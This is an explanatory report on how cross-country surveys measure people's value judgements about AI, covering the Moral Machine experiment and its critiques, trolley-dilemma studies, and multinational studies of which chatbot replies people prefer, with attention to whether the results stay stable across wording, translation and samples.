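# Cultural variation in value judgements about AI and the stability of cross-country survey results

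## What is being measured when many countries are asked how AI should behave?

In cross-national studies of AI ethics, researchers ask people in different countries how AI should behave and compare the answers. Some questions are about feelings, such as whether the spread of AI is exciting or worrying. Others are about conduct, such as whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, or what a chatbot should say when a user wants help with something legal but harmful. Researchers usually present the results as a comparison between nations, and readers tend to attribute the differences to culture. That interpretation assumes that the questions measured people's moral outlook and that the differences would appear again if the survey were repeated.

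Pollsters ask in order to describe public opinion. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 37 countries for a report of September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) gives the aim as helping the public, the media and decision-makers understand important topics. Academic psychologists and political scientists want to explain why moral views vary. AI companies ask because they must decide what their products do when nobody has given an instruction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its approach in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models are intended to behave, and it includes many defaults for cases where neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. OpenAI believes that greater intelligence will not settle all of these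 defaults, since models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". The company collects public feedback, partly through a programme it calls collective alignment.

If a survey found that Indian and German users want different things from a chatbot, a company could reasonably ship a different default for each group. But if the difference came from a translator's choice of word, those defaults would reflect the translation rather than what users want.

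### Values, attitudes and moral judgements

A value is a general standard, such as fairness or respect for elders, that a person uses to judge many cases. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as driverless cars. A moral judgement is a verdict that a particular act, by a person or a machine, is right, wrong or better than another.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed value questions for the European Social Survey. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) stresses that values apply across situations (honesty matters at work, in sport and among friends) and that people rank them against one another. His questions mention no policy or product. Respondents read a short portrait of a person, such as a woman who thinks it "important that every person in the world be treated equally", and rate how much that person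 is like them on a six-point scale.

Pew Research Center (2026) measures an attitude towards AI by regularly asking US adults whether its increased use in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both.

To get a moral judgement, a researcher has to describe an act. For example, the researcher might ask whether it is acceptable for a company to let an AI system reject job applicants before any human has read their applications. Two people who care equally about equal treatment can disagree because one thinks human recruiters are prejudiced and the other thinks the software is. It would be wrong to report their answers as a difference in how much they value fairness, because they disagree about a fact.

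Answers to attitude questions can also reflect forecasts rather than values. A respondent could choose concern on Pew's question simply because he expects to lose his job, and Lippert reports pessimism across the 37 countries about what AI will do to jobs and economic inequality. People with almost any set of values could share that pessimism, so more concern in one country than another doesn't necessarily mean that its people care more about human control.

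Survey researchers usually infer people's values from attitude questions, which Schwartz calls hazardous because several values may lie behind one opinion. Much of his evidence concerns a four-item scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into materialists and post-materialists by the goals they choose for their country. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, and the direction of the change depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main problem at the time. In Israel, the people who most wanted citizens to have more say in government, supposedly a post-materialist goal, were those who put most weight on conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz suggests this was because they detested the government's policies and felt ignored.

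Questions about regulating AI have the same problem. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. Americans who oppose government regulation of AI may be judging their current government rather than regulation in general.

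National differences in values may be modest. Drawing on data from 82 countries, *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ greatly in how they rank values, but that the average ranking is similar in most societies.

### Four ways of asking

Opinion questions are the cheapest method. Respondents pick from a short list or say how far they agree with a statement. The format matters. Pew makes people weigh excitement against concern, while the surveys behind Stanford HAI's chapter measure excitement and nervousness separately, so both can rise at once. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points and excitement by 2 between 2024 and 2025. The topic matters too. Gallup, another American pollster, also covered 37 countries and published its results five days after Pew. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) found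 that optimism outweighed concern, while Pew's headline was about job losses. Both findings can be right, since a person may welcome a technology and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

Dilemmas present a specific case instead of a general topic. They are often forced choices, in which respondents must pick one option and cannot decline or call the options equal. A famous example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which people a self-driving car should spare. A forced choice makes everyone choose, including people who think the options are equally bad, and nobody can tell afterwards which answers came from those people.

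People who rank chatbot replies read two or more answers to the same prompt and put them in order of preference. Developers use these rankings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The rankers are never asked a moral question directly, so researchers have to infer any principle behind their choices, and people may have preferred a reply because it was clearer.

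Open interviews let people answer in their own words, which can reveal ambivalence that fixed-choice answers hide. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) emphasizes the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's interviews with 28 people about equality. Her subjects readily answered fixed-choice questions, but when free to talk they would "shade, modulate, deny, retract, or just grind to a halt in frustration". One man could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought most of the rich undeserving but was also angry at welfare cheats. Open interviews have small samples, however, and their answers are laborious to code. When interviewers in a 1987 American survey wrote down people's reasons, experienced coders classified 10% to 15% of cases differently, even though the survey covered only one country.

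### Four meanings of stability

A result is stable if it holds when one thing changes, so it is necessary to say which thing.

A survey result is stable across time if a later survey gives the same result. A national figure can be stable even when individuals change their answers. Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later, but those totals don't show how many people switched in each direction. A result is stable across wording if it holds when the question is phrased differently or has different answer options. It is stable across languages if it holds in translation, so that a bilingual person would answer both versions the same way. It is stable across samples if another group from the same country gives the same result, such as a random sample of adults instead of visitors to a website.

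A result can have one of these properties without the others. If a pollster reuses a Japanese questionnaire with a mistranslated word every year, the error will make Japan stand out each time, and the steady trend will make the result seem reliable.

Some value questions give fairly consistent results across question formats and when repeated. Schwartz compared his portraits with an older questionnaire in which people rate abstract values directly. The two methods gave similar average rankings of ten values, with correlations of .95 among Israeli students, .99 among German students and .83 between two Italian samples a year apart. When students filled in the portraits twice, the correlation between their first and second scores (test-retest reliability) ranged from .62 to .88, depending on the value and the country. The interval was only two weeks in Israel and six in Germany, and answers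 to questions about a fast-changing technology may well be less stable.

### What a gap between two countries contains

Imagine that 60% of respondents in one country and 45% in another say that an AI system should always obey its user. The observed gap is 15 points, and it is a sum:

observed gap = true gap + scale use + translation + sampling + random error

The survey measures only the total gap, and any of the terms that make it up can be negative. The 15-point gap could be a true gap of 5 points plus 4 from scale use, 3 from translation, 2 from sampling and 1 from random error. It could also be a true gap of 20 points that the other terms together reduced by 5.

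Differences in scale use come from response styles, which are habits of using answer scales in a certain way whatever the question. Schwartz finds that some people rate nearly everything as highly important while others keep to the middle of the scale. Suppose Ana rates equality 6 out of 6 and averages 5.5 over all values, while Ben rates it 5 and averages 4. Ana's raw score is higher, but she rates equality half a point above her average, while Ben rates it a full point above his. One of Schwartz's remedies is to subtract each person's own average, which a pollster who asks only one question about AI cannot do.

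A false friend can change the meaning of a translated survey question. The French *concerné* usually means "involved" or "affected", so a translator who used it for Pew's "concerned" would no longer be asking about worry.

Sampling effects arise when a survey reaches different kinds of people in different countries. A survey that recruits only people who are already online will miss few adults in a country where nearly everyone is connected, but many in a country where half the population is not. For years Pew ran its American panel entirely online, and it included adults who had no internet at home by providing them with tablets and data plans.

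Random error comes from which people happen to be interviewed. It is the only term for which pollsters routinely publish a margin. Pew Research Center gives plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for its June 2026 sample of 3,488. The margin on a difference between two such samples is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. With simple random samples of 1,000 in each country and answers near 50%, it is about 4.4 points. The imagined gap of 15 points is well above that, but a larger sample shrinks only this term and would not correct errors caused by bad translation.

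### Reporting a view or building one

The sum assumes that there is a true gap to find, and therefore that people hold a view before anyone asks. Most opinion research assumes this too. Someone who already holds a view should give the same answer next month, unless she has changed her mind, and the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on surveys that had interviewed the same Americans about every two years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real view, later called a "non-attitude", and chose an option more or less at random, while the others held firm opinions. If a share *s* of the public never changes its answer and the rest toss a coin,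 the share who answer alike twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, which would mean that three people in ten held a firm view.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which used interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, rejected the thesis that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a true attitude can still vary a little. Christopher Achen also objected, because he thought that people's attitudes were stable and that loosely worded questions made them hard to express. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe the dispute as being over whether people's minds or the survey questions are vague.

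John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people have too many views rather than none. They assume that most people hold opposing "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side, on most issues. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, though recently used ones are more likely to. People then answer by averaging those that come to mind, which in a hurried interview may be only one. A teacher in their study emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

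On this account, a person's repeated answers should vary around a stable average. Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour strict rules for AI. If she answers from whichever one comes to mind, she gives the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, the probability rises to about 0.81, so people who have thought more about a subject should give more consistent answers. In a country of people like her, each answering from one consideration, about 80% will favour strict rules in every survey, although about a third will have changed their answer since the last one. A steady national percentage is therefore weak evidence that people's opinions are settled.

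The accounts differ more in what they predict about rewording. Converse's people who answer as if tossing a coin have no particular reason to shift in the same direction when a question changes. People who construct an answer when asked do, because new wording or a new preceding question brings the same consideration to mind for many of them. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked about American reporters in Russia. In other experiments on question order, people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought important shifted by 19 points on average, and the rest did not shift.

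Zaller and Feldman also looked for the conflicting considerations directly by surveying 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. Among people prompted to think before answering, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides of an issue over the two interviews. Among those who gave their reasons just after answering, people whose reasons all supported one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. People with evenly divided reasons did so 50% to 59% of the time, though there were only 7 to 11 of them per question. Conflicting reasons within a single interview barely predicted whether people would repeat their answer, which is a problem for international surveys that interview each person once.

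All this evidence comes from Americans talking about politics, and Zaller has since acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the idea of non-attitudes to rankings of chatbot replies, and warns that a reward model may learn framing effects and random responses as if they were human values. It makes an exception for choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply, where preferences are probably stable.

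How much people make up their answers about AI on the spot probably differs from country to country. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little. People who have barely heard of AI have few thoughts of their own about it, so they must rely more on what the question tells them. Rewording a question could then change the Kenyan figure a lot but not the American one, and the gap between the two countries would change even though nobody had changed their mind.

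## Did the Moral Machine show that countries judge self-driving cars differently?

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare, and it is the best-known attempt to map national differences in moral judgements about machines. An international team of researchers opened it in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million people had made 39.6 million decisions on it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the visitors came from 233 countries and territories, and that countries with similar cultures tended to make similar choices. Choices differed between countries, but how large the differences look depends a good deal on how the researchers asked, who answered and how the public website presents the results.

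### Thirteen crashes a session

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of two pictures. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A written description appears only if the visitor asks for it.

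A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them cover six comparisons, with two dilemmas for each: younger or older characters, women or men, fit or large people, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The other is entirely random. The software also varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine features and about 26 million possible dilemmas. The site was in English at first, and the team later added nine languages, using back-translation to catch errors.

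No visitor could judge more than a tiny share of these dilemmas. The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, however, so the researchers could pool everyone's answers and estimate the effect of each feature separately. Their measure was the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one of its features changes. For age it is

AMCE = Σ P(r) × [P(spared | younger, r) − P(spared | older, r)]

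where *r* stands for one combination of the other features and P(*r*) for how often that combination occurs.

Suppose the only feature besides age is position. Half of all groups stand in the car's path, and the other half will die only if the car swerves. Visitors spare younger groups 70% of the time when those groups are in the path and 80% when they are not. They spare older groups 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. The difference between younger and older groups is 50 percentage points in both positions, so the AMCE is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.50.

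In the Moral Machine, the younger group always faces an older one, so sparing one group kills the other. If visitors spare the younger group in a share *p* of choices, the AMCE is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The same conversion works for the other features. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the nine worldwide values, and the last column below converts each into a share of choices.

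| Preference | AMCE | Share of choices (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

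The measured values depend on the study's design as well as on who visited the site. Awad and colleagues expect that the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would have been half as large if they had given equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men.

### What countries share and where they part

The direction of these preferences hardly varies. Almost half a million visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves, and on average men and women, conservatives and progressives, and religious and non-religious people leaned the same way on all nine features. The direction is nearly as consistent across countries. In each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, visitors on balance spared the larger group, the younger group and the group of higher status.

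Awad and colleagues compared the worldwide preferences with the only official guidelines at the time, which a German government ethics commission had issued in 2017. The commission's Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life, and the visitors agreed. Visitors also strongly favoured sacrificing a few people to save many, which Rule 9 leaves open. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, whereas visitors strongly preferred to spare the young. The researchers warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car first sacrifices a child, but they do not conclude that Germany should change the rule.

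The team converted each country's nine AMCEs into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most similar countries until three large clusters remained. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than the others, and Southern countries had a stronger one. Southern countries also put less weight on saving humans rather than pets and more on saving women and fit people. All three clusters gave similar weight to sparing people who were crossing legally.

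The clusters roughly resemble familiar cultural regions. When the researchers cut the tree into nine groups and matched them one to one with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to values surveys, the two groupings agreed on 54% of countries, far more than random groupings did. Still, Vietnam and Tunisia landed in the same group as the United States and Britain. Language does not seem to have created the pattern, since nearly the same clusters appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures. The small changes were mainly among countries with French ties.

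National choices also correlated with other characteristics of the countries. The more a country's culture differs from American culture, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its visitors' choices differed from Americans' (a rank correlation of 0.49 over 72 countries). Visitors from individualistic countries had stronger preferences for saving more lives (0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who cross illegally, although a one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law was associated with a difference of only 3.4 points. Visitors from countries with greater income inequality favoured high-status characters more.

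The correlations are good evidence that the website recorded real differences between national groups of visitors, because pure noise would not correlate with independent measures. They are weaker evidence about what caused those differences. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who live with inequality may absorb it into their moral judgements, but also that well-off people may be overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries. If so, the correlation with inequality reflects who used the website in Brazil or South Africa, and a random sample of adults might not reproduce it.

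### How a display can enlarge a gap

The project's public portal gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for every preference. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, who used these scores to test language models that might control robots, explain how the portal calculates them:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

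The lowest of 117 countries therefore gets 0.00 and the highest gets 1.00, however close together they are. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means only that it came last. Japanese visitors still saved the larger group in about 69% of their choices (an AMCE of 0.374).

In the researchers' plots, national AMCEs for sparing more lives run up to about 0.60. If that is the highest value, the American score of 0.68 corresponds roughly to an AMCE of 0.374 + 0.68 × 0.226, or about 0.53, which means Americans saved the larger group in about 76% of their choices. The gap between a score of 0 and the American score would then be about 8 percentage points, which the rescaling stretches over more than two-thirds of the portal's scale.

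Each country's score also depends on which other countries are included. Ng and Kasneci could reproduce the portal's age scores only by leaving out Guernsey and Réunion, two small territories with the highest AMCEs for sparing the young. Including them changed some scores by up to 0.12, even though the survey answers were the same.

The z-scores behind the clusters have a similar effect. National AMCEs for staying on course all lie between roughly 0 and 0.1, while those for saving humans rather than pets range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Standardising gives both features the same influence on which countries count as similar. This is a normal step in cluster analysis and helps to find patterns, but a chart of z-scores cannot show whether a difference that stands out is large in absolute terms.

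### Who the visitors were

Visitors came to the Moral Machine because they had heard about the site, not because researchers had selected them. Of those who described themselves, only 27% were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. The researchers argue that such people are similar to the likely first buyers of self-driving cars, which is plausible but does not make them representative of their countries.

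They tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American answers. They sorted visitors into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, then gave more weight to people in groups that had too few visitors compared with census data. For example, if older women on low incomes made up 4% of adults but 0.5% of visitors, each of them would count eight times. Twenty groups had no visitors, but these covered less than 4% of the population. Reweighting changed little except the weak preference for sparing pedestrians, and the five strongest preferences kept their order.

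This is reassuring about the American averages, but it assumes that the older women who visited the site think like those who did not, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries. Comparisons between countries could still be misleading, because visitors may have been fairly typical of the population in one country and an unusual elite in another.

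National sample sizes also varied widely, from 101 people to 448,125. Suppose 101 people play one session each and so judge 202 age dilemmas, sparing the younger side 74.5% of the time. Even if every answer is independent, the margin of error on the AMCE is 2 × 1.96 × √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202), or about 0.12, which is a large part of the spread between countries. Small samples can easily produce extreme values by chance, which may help to explain why places like Guernsey ranked at the top.

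### Adding an option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine is a forced choice, so visitors who think that a car should ignore age have no button for that opinion.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people can ask for equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the population. They asked eight general questions about how carmakers should program self-driving cars, each about a single feature such as age, rather than showing crashes. Half the respondents, chosen at random, had to say which group the car should kill and which it should save. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", or the equivalent for other groups, such as men and women.

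The forced version gave much the same pattern as the Moral Machine, but the equality option changed it drastically. One objection is that this option was the only one that did not mention killing. A second study, with 843 Americans, therefore reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question.

| Feature | Forced choice | Chose equality, first wording | Chose equality, second wording |
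|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Sex | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the second study, most people also wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% would spare people who obey the law over those who break it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and the other also considered personal features such as age and sex. Nearly 90% chose the car that ignored personal features.

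Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but it would be wrong to conclude that people want racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to sex, age and status.

The Moral Machine team replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the equality option, since the same policy could be described much less attractively as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's own results support this objection: support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions under their second, more neutral wording. The team also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided on other grounds when playing, and that if millions had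 done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. This is true, but someone can want cars to ignore age and still tend to save the child when forced to choose between a child and a grandmother.

Their other evidence came from an unpublished part of the website. After a session, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the 585,531 people in this analysis still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and those crossing legally. For sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians, the most common answer was equal treatment. Slider and dilemma answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the sliders.

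The sliders are a weaker test than you would expect from the number of users. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that users were reluctant to contradict themselves. They also point out that the equality option in Bigman and Gray's survey is ambiguous, because it could mean that the car should ignore personal features or that it should choose at random. A random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, but almost nobody in the survey wanted to save fewer people.

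Bigman and Gray showed that a large AMCE for a personal feature does not mean people want cars to use that feature. This is true even of age, where most Americans chose equality under the less flattering wording. The reply showed that the size of the majority for equality depends heavily on phrasing, and that some preferences remain when people can choose to have none. The preference for saving more lives held up best, with 81.6% in favour in the second study. A weaker preference for saving children also remained, with 38.8% choosing it and hardly anyone preferring to save the elderly.

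Neither side showed how an equality option affects differences between countries, though it could matter a great deal. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and the reply pools slider answers from all over the world. The AMCE for sparing the young might be 0.50 in one country and 0.35 in another. Forced choices would give the second figure if 35% of people there always saved the young and the rest did not care and clicked at random. They would give the same figure if everybody had a firm view, with 67.5% for the young and 32.5% for the old. In the first case most people would be content with a car that ignores age, and in the second they would disagree about which age group it should favour.

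Favouring high-status characters was the one preference that visitors rejected when they could state their views openly. The link between this preference and a country's inequality may reflect unconscious bias in unequal societies, but it is poor evidence that people there want cars to protect executives before homeless people.

### Why comparing AMCEs can mislead

Even accurate AMCEs can give a false picture of how groups differ. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) explain in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that an AMCE measures the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. When researchers use AMCEs to compare how much two groups favour a feature, the sign and size of the difference can depend on the baseline they chose.

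In a hypothetical experiment that mixes children, adults and elderly people at random, people in country A save children 70% of the time, adults 50% and the elderly 30%. In country B the figures are 70%, 40% and 40%. If the elderly are the baseline, the AMCE for children is 0.40 in A and 0.30 in B, so A seems to favour children more. If adults are the baseline, it is 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B, and the ranking reverses. Yet both countries save children equally often. Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing these percentages, known as marginal means.

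The nine national AMCEs in the Moral Machine largely avoid this problem because each compares two sides that always face each other. Swapping the baseline would reverse the sign in every country but leave the size of the gaps unchanged. Ranking countries by their sympathy for a single character, such as the homeless person, would bring the problem back, because the researchers measure each character against an ordinary adult. Even a two-sided AMCE makes the gap between countries look larger than the difference in their choices. If people in two countries save the young 75% and 70% of the time, their AMCEs are 0.50 and 0.40, so a gap of 5 percentage points appears as 10.

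Careless clicking also pulls every AMCE towards zero, but it is probably not the main reason that countries differ. It should weaken all of a country's preferences together, yet across the 130 countries the preference for saving humans is unrelated to the preference for saving the young.

### Dilemmas without a machine

If these national differences come from people's general moral outlook rather than their ideas about self-driving cars, similar differences should appear when a human makes the decision. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem, collected on a separate part of the Moral Machine website. In each, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one. In Switch, he diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop,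 the side track leads back to the five, but the one person's body stops the boxcar. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person into the boxcar's path.

On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. In an earlier 19-country project that the researchers cite, people accepted Switch more often than Loop in 17 countries. The other two countries had small samples, and their differences were not statistically significant. Because the order recurs so widely, it probably reflects something about human psychology in general.

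*Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022), a University of Waikato summary, describes another large project, in which Bence Bago and more than 260 co-authors collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries. They tested whether people judge a sacrifice more harshly when it requires physical force and when the victim's death is the means of saving others. Both factors mattered, and the summary reports no cultural variation in responses to the dilemmas.

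That last finding should be read with some caution. In one of the studies, 9,844 people judged a trolley problem, but the researchers excluded many of them, including people who already knew such dilemmas. After all exclusions, 3,984 people remained across 45 countries, an average of about 89 per country. A sample of that size can show that force and intention matter on average but still miss moderate differences between countries.

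In the 42-country study, levels of acceptance did vary. The gap between Switch and Loop appeared to vary mainly among countries with small samples, which suggests chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, so sampling error cannot easily explain it. Across 23 countries, acceptance of all three sacrifices was higher where people can easily form new relationships, a quality called relational mobility (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the variation may be in what people are willing to say, although the researchers think social pressure could also change what people believe.

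Some country differences have recurred in other samples. On the Moral Machine website, Chinese participants accepted sacrificing one person for five less often than Americans did. An earlier survey with random samples of 1,000 people had found the same difference in all three dilemmas, whereas a typical respondent to the website's optional survey was a young, educated man. Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives in the car dilemmas and was also among the Asian countries least willing to sacrifice one person for five. The Japanese results are weaker evidence of a stable difference, because both come from volunteers on the same website.

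The evidence for a difference between Russia and the West is weaker. One study found that Russians accepted sacrifice less often than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger survey of Russians and Americans found no difference. The difference between East and West also shrinks when the data include more countries. The United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept sacrifice, and China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia, so researchers who compared only these countries probably overestimated how much the two regions differ.

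## What do people in different countries want chatbots to say and do?

People mostly ask chatbots for ordinary things, such as a wedding toast or help with a difficult conversation, but they can still disagree about what a good reply contains. Several research teams, most of them at AI companies, have asked people in many countries about this. They found wide disagreement among people in the same country. Whether they also found differences between countries depended heavily on what they asked participants to do.

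### Choosing among replies in five countries

The largest representative survey comes from Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region.

Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", and picked a favourite from four short replies to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta language model. The researchers selected the other three to differ on a known value dimension, with one at each end and one balanced. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of the two dimensions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational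 values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. For example, if a user is struggling with a loss, a traditional reply might appeal to the user's faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time.

A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and a person's score was the average of their choices. Someone who chose two secular-rational replies, one balanced and one traditional would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.63. The researchers scored the survival and self-expression replies the same way.

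In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced middle, but on each dimension many people scored clearly on either side. The national distributions were so similar that the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, so little of the variance in scores can lie between countries. This is surprising, because Inglehart and Welzel chose these dimensions for how well they separate countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts are the reason. World Values Survey questions cover God, abortion and national pride, whereas their prompts covered topics like travel and writing. Even a devout person may not want a list of productivity tips to mention God.

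Part of the spread within countries is probably noise. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each American answered about seven on each, and on average fewer than three of those answers counted. If people picked at random among the other three replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(1/6)/√2.7, or about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in a country where nobody had any leanings, many people would therefore appear to have strong ones. The researchers had also favoured these two dimensions because individuals differed most on them in an exploratory study of about 200 people per country. The evidence that national averages are similar is stronger than the evidence about how much individuals differ.

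Countries differed most clearly in how often people chose Llama's default reply, a choice that the main analysis leaves out. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which may be why Indians chose it less often. But its style may also have differed, since the model wrote it as a plain answer and wrote the others to illustrate a perspective. Americans also read the original English, while the French, Italians, Brazilians and half of the Indians read translations. Random clicking would pull every country's figure towards 25%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If attentive Indians had the same tastes as Americans, 72% of Indian respondents would have had to click at random to produce the 35% figure.

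Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge replies to their own questions differently, and that 60 prompts is a small number. Participants may also have ranked replies more by clarity than by values, as in other rankings of replies.

Their main warning is that the rankings developers normally collect could make Brazilians and Americans look alike simply because both were offered similar replies. People can choose only among the replies they see, and 21 leading models tended to give similar ones. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. When a model produced four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply and 30% a survival-oriented one. Telling the model to write four replies with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and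 53%.

The team used the improved method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how annotators disagree.

### Comparing public preferences with a company's rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI studied whether people agree with its Model Spec by surveying about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, and ranked four possible replies to each prompt. Participants had to be able to read English, but could explain their choices in their native language.

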